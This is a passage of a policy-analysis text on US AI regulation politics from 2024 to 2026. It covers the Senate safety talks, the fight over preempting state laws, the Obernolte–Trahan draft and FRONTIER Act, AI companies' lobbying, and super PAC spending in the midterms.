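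A year later Newsom signed the narrower SB 53. On the one-dimensional scale this is easy to explain, because he wanted some regulation and SB 53 fell inside the range he would accept, while SB 1047 fell outside it. His stated reasons for the veto fit less well, because SB 53 also selects models by the computing power used to train them, the approach he had criticised. This suggests that how demanding the duties were mattered more to him than the veto message implied. A forecaster in 2024 who took the message at face value would have advised Wiener to drop the compute threshold, which might not have helped.

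### The Senate talks of 2026

Three US senators spent much of 2026 trying to agree on a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. John Thune was the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks. On September 11, Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) described the terms under discussion. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might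 get the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

The choice of negotiators made sense given who could block the bill. Thune controlled the floor and Cruz the committee. Republicans held 53 seats and needed seven Democrats to end debate, and Klobuchar was there to help find them. The package also gave each party something it would probably not have got alone, since Democrats would have opposed a bill that only overrode state laws and many Republicans would have opposed one that only let the government block releases.

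But the talks moved slowly. Cruz cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The main dispute, in Stan's account, was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Most of these laboratories belong to the Energy Department, while CAISI, which already tests frontier models, belongs to the Commerce Department. The choice of tester would therefore affect which committees oversee the work, which may be part of why the dispute was hard to settle.

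Cantwell wasn't one of the three negotiators, but she could still make a deal harder. She had said she opposed a light-touch approach and would oppose overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Other Democrats might have hesitated to vote for a bill that their party's senior member on the committee called inadequate.

Anyone forecasting the bill's chances in September would have had to revise their forecast several times. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) still rated it the most likely vehicle for action that year. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was no bipartisan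 agreement on the text and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks after an election when the outgoing Congress still sits.

Congress also had little time to pass a bill. Rozen noted that the House planned to sit for only one week before the November 3 elections, and the Senate for three. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, sought unanimous consent for a shorter bill that would require companies to keep a "kill switch" for their AI systems, but the Senate blocked that too. According to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, he thought a broader AI bill was certainly impossible before the elections and probably impossible in the lame-duck session.

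Suppose an analyst in early September had given the Senate bill a 60% chance of getting past each of five potential blockers: Cruz, Thune, the seven Democrats, Johnson and Trump. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about an 8% chance of getting past them all. That is too low if the blockers' decisions were connected, as they surely were, since Johnson and Trump would have found a deal easier to accept if Thune and Cruz backed it. Even so, a forecaster who looked only at the progress of negotiations between Cruz, Thune and the Democrats would have ignored Johnson and Trump, who had publicly dismissed the case for regulation.

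The elections changed each side's reasons to settle. Cruz and Thune lose their positions on January 3, 2027, so they may prefer a deal they can still shape. Democrats have less reason to hurry, because they can expect to write the next draft themselves. But Trump would probably be more likely to sign a bill that Cruz and Thune had agreed to than one Democrats wrote alone. Both sides have little time, because an unfinished bill dies with the outgoing Congress. If a bill reaches the president in the last days of that Congress, he can block it by not signing it, and Congress will have no chance to override him.

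### After the change of control

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms, so most of the positions that can block a bill will change hands. *Peltola’s Alaska Victory Gives Democrats a 56-44 Senate Majority* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they will hold 56 Senate seats. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cites an Associated Press estimate that they will hold about 255 of the 435 House seats.

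| Blocking position | Until January 3, 2027 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| House floor | Johnson (R) | Jeffries (D), as expected Speaker |
| Senate floor | Thune (R) | Schumer (D) |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Cruz (R) | Probably Cantwell (D) |
| 60 votes to end Senate debate | Republicans need 7 Democrats | Democrats need 4 Republicans |
| Signature or veto | Trump (R) | Trump (R) |

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) refers to Hakeem Jeffries as Speaker-designate. Chuck Schumer was elected Senate majority leader on December 1, defeating Chris Van Hollen (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Cantwell's place in the table is a guess based on seniority.

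A bill might conceivably win four Republican votes. Cruz, Thune, Kennedy and Josh Hawley have each sponsored or negotiated an AI safety bill, though not the same one. A majority of senators could also abolish the 60-vote rule, as earlier majorities did for nominations, but the president could still veto the bill.

The new blockers may stop bills for being too weak as well as too strong. Cantwell's objections to a light-touch law will carry more weight if she decides what the committee takes up. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. Because of this split, Democrats could chair every committee and still fail to agree on a bill.

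Part of the disagreement is about which committee should do the work. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had already asked the Senate's leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea on November 19 in a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, asking for a committee that would work alongside the existing ones and have enough power and resources to help the Senate keep up with the technology (Hickenlooper 2026). Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers, stronger oversight by existing committees, and early movement on bills that already have bipartisan support (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). House Democrats had begun preparing their own select committee with subpoena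 power (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

How a select committee affects a bill's chances depends on the terms of the resolution that creates it, so supporters of regulation should probably care more about those terms than about whether the committee exists. Many select committees can hold hearings but can't send bills to the floor, and a committee of this kind could draw attention to AI without changing who can block a law. If the Senate let a select committee handle AI bills in place of the Commerce Committee, the power to block them would move from the Commerce chair to the select committee's chair. If both committees had to approve a bill, there would be one more veto player, which by Tsebelis's argument can't make passage any easier.

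### What the president's veto still decides

Before the elections, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Even if all Democrats voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 35 in the House. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes of Trump's first term.

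Congress occasionally overrides a veto. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Large majorities in both chambers overrode him within days, since few members of either party wanted to go without a defence bill. An AI provision in such a bill would have a better chance of becoming law than the same text alone, though Republicans could demand its removal in exchange for their votes.

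A divided government can still pass important laws. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew counted major laws since 1946 and found about as many under divided government as when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. One possible explanation, from Krehbiel's model, is that even a president whose party controls Congress usually needs votes from the other party to end debate in the Senate. Trump's threat may also be less firm for AI than for other subjects. Giella called AI one of the few policy areas with bipartisan support and suggested that Trump might have to reconsider. But Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

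Either chamber of Congress can create a select committee, hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's approval. Hendrix and Jackson list technology investigations that Democrats have promised for 2027. None of these would impose a binding safety rule on a developer. For that, supporters need a bill that Trump will sign or let become law, or one for which about 46 Republicans across the two chambers will vote to override his veto.

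## Who joins forces for and against AI laws?

Unions, child-safety groups and technology companies can't veto an AI bill, so they try to persuade the legislators and officials who can. They often do this alongside groups they disagree with on almost everything else. A coalition map lists the groups for and against a proposal, with their reasons, their resources and what would make them change sides.

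### How to draw the map

An analyst can start with an inventory like Meltsner's, add groups that would gain or lose from the proposal but have kept quiet, and note which legislators listen to each group. Letters to Congress, testimony and requests for amendments are fairly good evidence of what a group wants, but poor evidence of what it would accept, because a group that is still negotiating has reason to sound unwilling to compromise. What it settled for in an earlier dispute is a better guide to what it would accept.

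The analyst then works out why the groups are allied. They may support the same law, or they may only oppose the same bill and want different things instead. One way to tell is to imagine that the bill has failed and ask what each group would do next. A teachers' union might ask Congress for strict rules on AI at work, while a conservative who opposed the bill to protect states' rights might be content to do nothing.

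The map should also mark the members the alliance can't succeed without. A single senator may be essential, while a federation with millions of members may be dispensable if the legislators it influences would vote the same way without it.

Paul Sabatier, an American political scientist, argued in the 1980s that the most important alliances in a policy field, which he called advocacy coalitions, last a decade or more. They include officials, researchers and journalists as well as legislators and lobby groups, and shared beliefs hold them together. Sabatier divided these beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as how much liberty matters compared with equality. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field, and include views on which level of government should be in charge. Secondary beliefs concern details such as the size of a fine. People rarely give up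 deep or policy core beliefs, but they will bargain over secondary ones. So an alliance whose members agree only that a bill is bad will probably break up sooner than one whose members agree on what government should do.

A coalition trying to block a law has to win at only one stage, and its members can have incompatible reasons for opposing it. But a coalition trying to pass one has to agree on a text and get it past every veto player.

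The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws has gone roughly like this example. Suppose 100 legislators vote on a ban on state AI laws. Thirty want strict regulation and oppose the ban because Congress has nothing to replace the state laws with. Another thirty oppose it because they distrust federal power, and the other forty support it. The ban fails 60–40. If the thirty who want strict regulation then propose a federal law, those who distrust federal power will vote against it. The sponsors will need at least 21 votes from the forty who supported the ban, and the obvious offer is a ban on state laws.

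### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI. The clause set no federal rules in their place. The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority, so Republicans didn't need any Democratic votes.

But a simple majority could also remove the clause. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike it, they would need only four Republicans. One likely candidate was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She first negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate. It cut the ban to five years and was meant to protect some state laws on children and artists. In a letter to senators on June 30,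 the AFL-CIO (2025), the largest federation of American unions, called this compromise worse than the original.

Blackburn abandoned the deal the same day. In a statement quoted in a Center for American Progress (2025) report against moratoriums, she warned that the clause could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy.

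On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the ten-year moratorium. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) rightly calls this a clear rejection of the moratorium, but the 99 senators did not necessarily all oppose preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike the clause once the compromise had collapsed, and other Republicans probably also saw little point in defending a clause that was about to lose. The margin was a poor guide to whether preemption was finished, since Republican leaders tried again within five months.

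### The alliance against preemption

State officials of both parties were among the most consistent opponents of federal attempts to override state AI laws. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) mentions a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general that acted in November 2025. In June 2026, more than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose a later attempt. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. These legislators presumably disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but all of them would lose power if Congress overrode state laws.

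The other opponents had less in common. The table gives their main reasons, with a guess at what might change their minds.

| Group | Why it opposed preemption | What might change its position |
|---|---|---|
| State officials | They want to deal with harms in their own states | A clause limited to subjects Congress regulates itself |
| Child-safety groups | States have acted on chatbots and minors while Congress has not | A clear exemption for child-safety laws, or a strong federal one |
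| Unions | State laws can protect workers from unsafe uses of AI | Perhaps strong federal protection at work |
| Populist conservatives | They distrust large technology companies, federal power or both | For Blackburn, federal child-safety and privacy laws; for some others, nothing |
| Creators | State laws restrict voice imitation and require disclosure of training data | Federal rules that do the same |
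| AI safety groups | States have passed the only binding US safety laws for frontier models, and may pass stronger ones | Federal safety rules at least as strong as the state rules they replace |

The last column matters most to anyone trying to split the alliance. An exemption for child-safety laws could satisfy Blackburn, but it would do little for a union and nothing for Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

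### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption point out that developers sell the same model in every state. If states set different rules for building it, a company has to follow the strictest rule everywhere or make several versions, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. California's AB 2013, for example, requires start-ups as well as the largest laboratories to publish summaries of their training data. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that a patchwork of fifty laws would help China catch up and do little for consumers.

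Safety is also an argument for federal rules. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that only the federal government has the expertise and money to regulate frontier models well. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of an Illinois law that requires developers to hire outside auditors. Developers choose and pay the auditors, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to set detailed standards for them, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and withdraw the licences of bad ones.

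Bullock's argument supports a strong federal law, but many supporters of preemption want a weak one. Several AI companies and investors have lobbied for preemption and funded campaigns for it. President Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado (2026) takes a middle position, backing a single standard with transparency duties and independent audits. Supporters of preemption, like its opponents, are therefore divided over what should replace the state laws.

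### The defence bill and the White House plan

In November 2025 Trump demanded a single federal standard, and House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

The change of bill also changed which opponents were essential. In July, Democrats needed Republican help to remove the moratorium, so Blackburn and other conservatives were essential. The defence bill needed 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so 41 Democrats could block it alone if they were willing to delay military funding. Unions and consumer groups, which have more influence with Democrats, therefore mattered more than they had in July. An analyst who assumed the July alliances still mattered equally, without checking the voting rule, would have overestimated how much Republicans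 could gain by satisfying Blackburn.

Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. States kept legislating. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's governor that same month signed the RAISE Act, a transparency law for frontier models, and Illinois later approved SB 315, the law with the audit requirement.

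In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a law preempting state AI rules, with some exemptions. The exemptions listed in Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) include state laws on fraud, consumer protection, child protection and zoning, and rules for a state's own use of AI. Some of these exemptions answered objections that had helped defeat the moratorium. The child-protection exemption addressed part of Blackburn's complaint, and the zoning exemption would let local governments keep control over where companies build data centres.

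The exemptions did not satisfy state lawmakers who had written safety and discrimination laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the framework, but that it met conflict with both Democratic and Republican states. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with the president's support.

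### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, came out on June 4.

Obernolte and Trahan each made concessions. Obernolte accepted that the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to audits by licensed organisations. Trahan accepted a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into a national standard, which state attorneys general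 could help enforce. It would also override California's AB 2013 and part of the state's law on watermarking AI-generated content. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on subjects such as civil rights and consumer privacy would still apply.

The House Democrats' own AI commission rejected the draft the day it appeared. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026), its members stressed that they had spent months consulting labour, industry and civil society groups, so they may have objected partly because Trahan had gone around them. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat on the commission, complained that the draft left out many issues, and he promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026).

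In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions said "Hard no" to the bill and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained about an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets. Sabatier and his colleagues used the term "devil shift" for the tendency of people in a long dispute to see their opponents as more powerful and more hostile than they are. This tendency may have made each side more likely to see the compromise as a victory for the other.

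AI safety groups had more mixed views. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the audits but thought the draft didn't do enough to justify preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another safety group, had started running advertisements in Massachusetts before the draft was public, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, Roll Call reported.

Part of the problem was that nobody could be sure which state laws the draft would override. Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". A court might apply the phrase only to laws that mention AI development, but he thinks it would more likely consider what a law does in practice. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses,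 which states weren't allowed to regulate. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be invalid if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Child-safety groups therefore had reason to oppose the draft, even though its sponsors said it would leave states free to protect children.

Bullock predicted that most safety groups and some others, such as child-safety advocates, would support the bill or become neutral if it clearly replaced state frontier safety laws with equivalent federal ones and left other state laws alone. The sponsors partly tested this prediction seven weeks later, when they introduced a revised version of the draft's main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act.

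| | State laws blocked | Duration | Federal rules in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most AI-specific laws | 10 years | None |
| June 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating model development | 3 years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits |
| July 2026 FRONTIER Act | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date | Similar duties, plus emergency power to restrict a model |

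Several safety groups were friendlier to the new bill than to the June draft. Bullock, who had written that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, called the new bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. That comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that also includes Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws. The sponsors chose whom to quote, so the collection can't show how most groups reacted, but it is telling that they quoted no union or civil-rights group.

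Even the friendlier groups had objections. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake". In the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he welcomed some revisions but warned that state laws would lose force immediately, while the federal audit system would take years to set up. He also objected that the preemption would now be permanent.

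### Why the opponents have not passed a law

The alliance that defeated the moratorium agreed that states should keep their powers, which in Sabatier's terms is a policy core belief. But many members held that belief for practical reasons. Safety groups defended state laws because Congress had passed nothing better, so a good enough federal bill could win them over. Roy objected to preemption itself, so better audits would not remove his objection. Unions wanted protection at work, which a bill about catastrophic risks doesn't provide.

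Any sponsor who wants Republican votes faces pressure to include preemption of state laws, which many Republicans and the White House want most from a federal AI law. Stan reported that the Senate draft of September 2026 would also have overridden some state laws. But preemption may not be enough to win the president's support, because the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). If a sponsor weakens those requirements to satisfy the White House, safety groups have less reason to accept the loss of state laws.

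The Democratic victory in the midterms makes a broad moratorium unlikely in the next Congress, because Democratic leaders will control what reaches the floor. It also makes a bill without any preemption more likely to get a vote, and some bills introduced in November and December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force. But with 56 Senate seats, Democrats will still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill. If Republicans insist on preemption, Democrats will have to decide whether to accept it over the unions' objections.

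The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause might be an acceptable concession, but this depends on unions that have given little sign of agreeing. In June, responding to that month's broader draft, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said the federation would welcome a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but opposed preemption of state authority over its development and use, MeriTalk reported. Before forecasting how Democrats would vote on the narrower version, an analyst should find out whether the federation would campaign against it or only decline to endorse it.

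## What do AI companies want from regulation?

AI companies are usually the richest groups on a coalition map, but they don't all belong on the same side. Some have fought nearly every AI bill with serious penalties, while others have asked Congress to regulate them. To predict how a company will respond to a proposed rule, an analyst can start by estimating what the rule would cost the company and its rivals.

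### Who pays and who gains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A small group with a lot at stake will hire lobbyists and read every amendment, while millions of people who would each gain a little mostly won't.

| | A few gain | Many gain |
|---|---|---|
| A few pay | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public against an organised opponent |
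| Many pay | Client politics: the few usually get their way quietly | Majoritarian politics: parties and public opinion decide |

A transparency law for frontier models is an example of entrepreneurial politics, because it burdens a handful of developers and benefits the public. But the largest developers already publish safety frameworks, so the law would require little extra work from them, and they have less reason to fight it than that category suggests.

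Licensing starts in the same category but may become client politics. If licences are hard to get, the companies that already hold one face fewer competitors, and their customers pay higher prices.

A liability rule would make developers pay for harm that their models cause. Future victims can't organise because nobody knows yet who they are, but trial lawyers can, so this would probably be interest-group politics. A shield against liability is closer to client politics, with developers as the clients. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a shield for developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify these developers, and certification would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. If the certifiers were lenient, developers would get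 the shield without taking much more care, at the expense of future victims. The proposal therefore includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

### Why a company might ask for rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Established firms especially want control over who can enter the market. One of his examples was American trucking, where new firms applied for thousands of federal licences a year while the number of licensed carriers fell.

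An AI rule with high fixed costs could work in the same way. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Most frontier bills exempt the smaller company, but it would have to pay once it grew. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up enters the frontier tier. She argues that whether they protect incumbents depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Stigler's argument is probably weak for transparency laws, since a start-up that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to publish a safety plan. It is stronger for licensing, because waiting a year for approval could ruin a new company.

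The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays. The Baptists made the moral argument for the laws, which let the bootleggers sell more illegal liquor. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used this comparison in 2023 to attack supporters of AI regulation, casting executives who would profit from less competition as the bootleggers. The comparison also applies to his own side, since investors who would profit from light regulation fund groups that argue for it as a way to beat China. But a company's gain from an AI rule doesn't settle whether the rule is good, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't show that closing bars on Sundays was a bad idea.

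### Different companies, different interests

"The AI industry" includes companies that would pay for quite different rules:

| Kind of company | What it tends to want | What it has most reason to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | One national rule that also binds rivals | A delayed release while a rival's goes ahead |
| Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models | No duties that continue after release | Liability for what strangers do with the model |
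| Chip makers | As many buyers as possible, at home and abroad | Export controls, which Nvidia has opposed |
| Cloud firms | Freedom to rent computing power to any customer | Duties to identify and monitor customers |
| Investors | Fast growth across many holdings | Rules that make a company harder to sell |
| Start-ups | Exemptions for small firms and cheap access to others' models | Fixed costs and paperwork |

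AI companies' interests can diverge widely over a duty to monitor for dangerous requests. A company that runs its model on its own servers can meet the duty at some expense. Ball points out that open-weight developers often can't monitor use, and that anyone who has the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can remove the safeguards.

Many companies belong in several rows. Google develops models, designs chips, rents out computing power and owns part of Anthropic, so its lobbyists may have to weigh one division's interests against another's.

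### How four developers changed their positions

In 2023 the four developers that later dominated the debate all supported some form of oversight and signed the White House's voluntary commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for licensing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended testing and auditing. Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators, advised by a central technical agency, to a new "Department of AI". Meta stressed the benefits of releasing models openly.

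SB 1047 made AI companies take a position on a specific bill with penalties. OpenAI objected that frontier safety was a federal matter, and Meta objected that the bill would discourage open releases. Google also opposed it. Of the four, only Anthropic supported the bill, cautiously and after the legislature had amended it.

The four companies' positions diverged further in 2025. In March, OpenAI proposed that the federal government exempt developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. Google also asked for preemption and argued that developers often can't see or control how customers use their models. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium, and Anthropic later endorsed SB 53. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the other three signed.

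By June 2026 OpenAI was offering more in return for preemption. Its federal blueprint, which Khan examines clause by clause, would turn the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national standard and override state laws on the same risks. CAISI would have to test frontier models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing.

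OpenAI's shift from supporting voluntary testing to supporting mandatory testing may reflect a change of mind about the risks, but going without a federal law had also become worse for the company. In 2025 it faced mostly bills; a year later, two large states had frontier AI laws and Illinois was close to having one. The federal government had also begun to intervene without a statute. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration in June restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A company that expects such interventions has reason to prefer a law with fixed procedures and deadlines.

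### Do the lobbyists ask for the same thing?

AI companies' public statements are hard to check against their lobbying in the United States, because companies must disclose how much they spend and on which subjects, but not which side they took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on in the second quarter. This is consistent with the company's public positions, but Anthropic could have disclosed the same subjects if it had lobbied against those positions.

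Better evidence comes from EU documents that TIME published in June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for licensing. They showed that OpenAI had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since Altman wanted licences only for models above some level of capability. But OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future models and lighter ones on the products it already sold.

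Other requests are harder to interpret. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. Ball notes that developers risk breaking antitrust law when they share safety information. An exemption could therefore make models safer, but a loosely written one could also help the largest developers limit competition. To tell which purpose it served, an analyst would need the text and the names of the companies that asked for it.

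Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying (Fortune, 2026), while Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI then set new records in the second quarter, spending $1.97 million and $1.2 million respectively (CNBC figures, cited in Quartz, 2026). Meta still led the large technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier.

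Companies' lobbying totals cover every subject they lobby on, and Meta also lobbies on matters such as children's use of social media. So these totals can't show that Meta cares four or five times as much about AI rules as Anthropic does.

### The super PACs

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

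The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Citation Needed's election tracker names Anthropic as the network's chief funder. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's money frees the nonprofit to spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Brad Carson, who leads the network's Democratic arm, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The arrangement resembles the coalitions Yandle described, though the group has criticised Anthropic's safety record along with its competitors'.

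The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a figure of $19 million for all the safety-minded super PACs that backed him.

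Leading the Future had helped to defeat its target, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he promised not to take direction from either company. Rogelberg adds that Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, so he might well have won without either network's involvement.

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. Most of it went to primaries and safe seats. A few days before the November vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest spending on such a race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate. (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the figure at nearly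 $4.1 million.) Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's network did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, who lost his seat.

### What the money can show

Both networks had excellent records in the primaries. CNBC counted 25 wins and one loss for the candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two primaries still to come. But if each of those 26 candidates already had a 95% chance of winning, about 25 would be expected to win even if the network changed no votes. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which Leading the Future copied, mostly backed favourites. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

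The November losses are just as hard to interpret. Democrats gained seats across the country, so Graham might have lost regardless of how much money supported her. But her opponent's nickname for her suggests that a rival can attack a candidate for benefiting from AI money.

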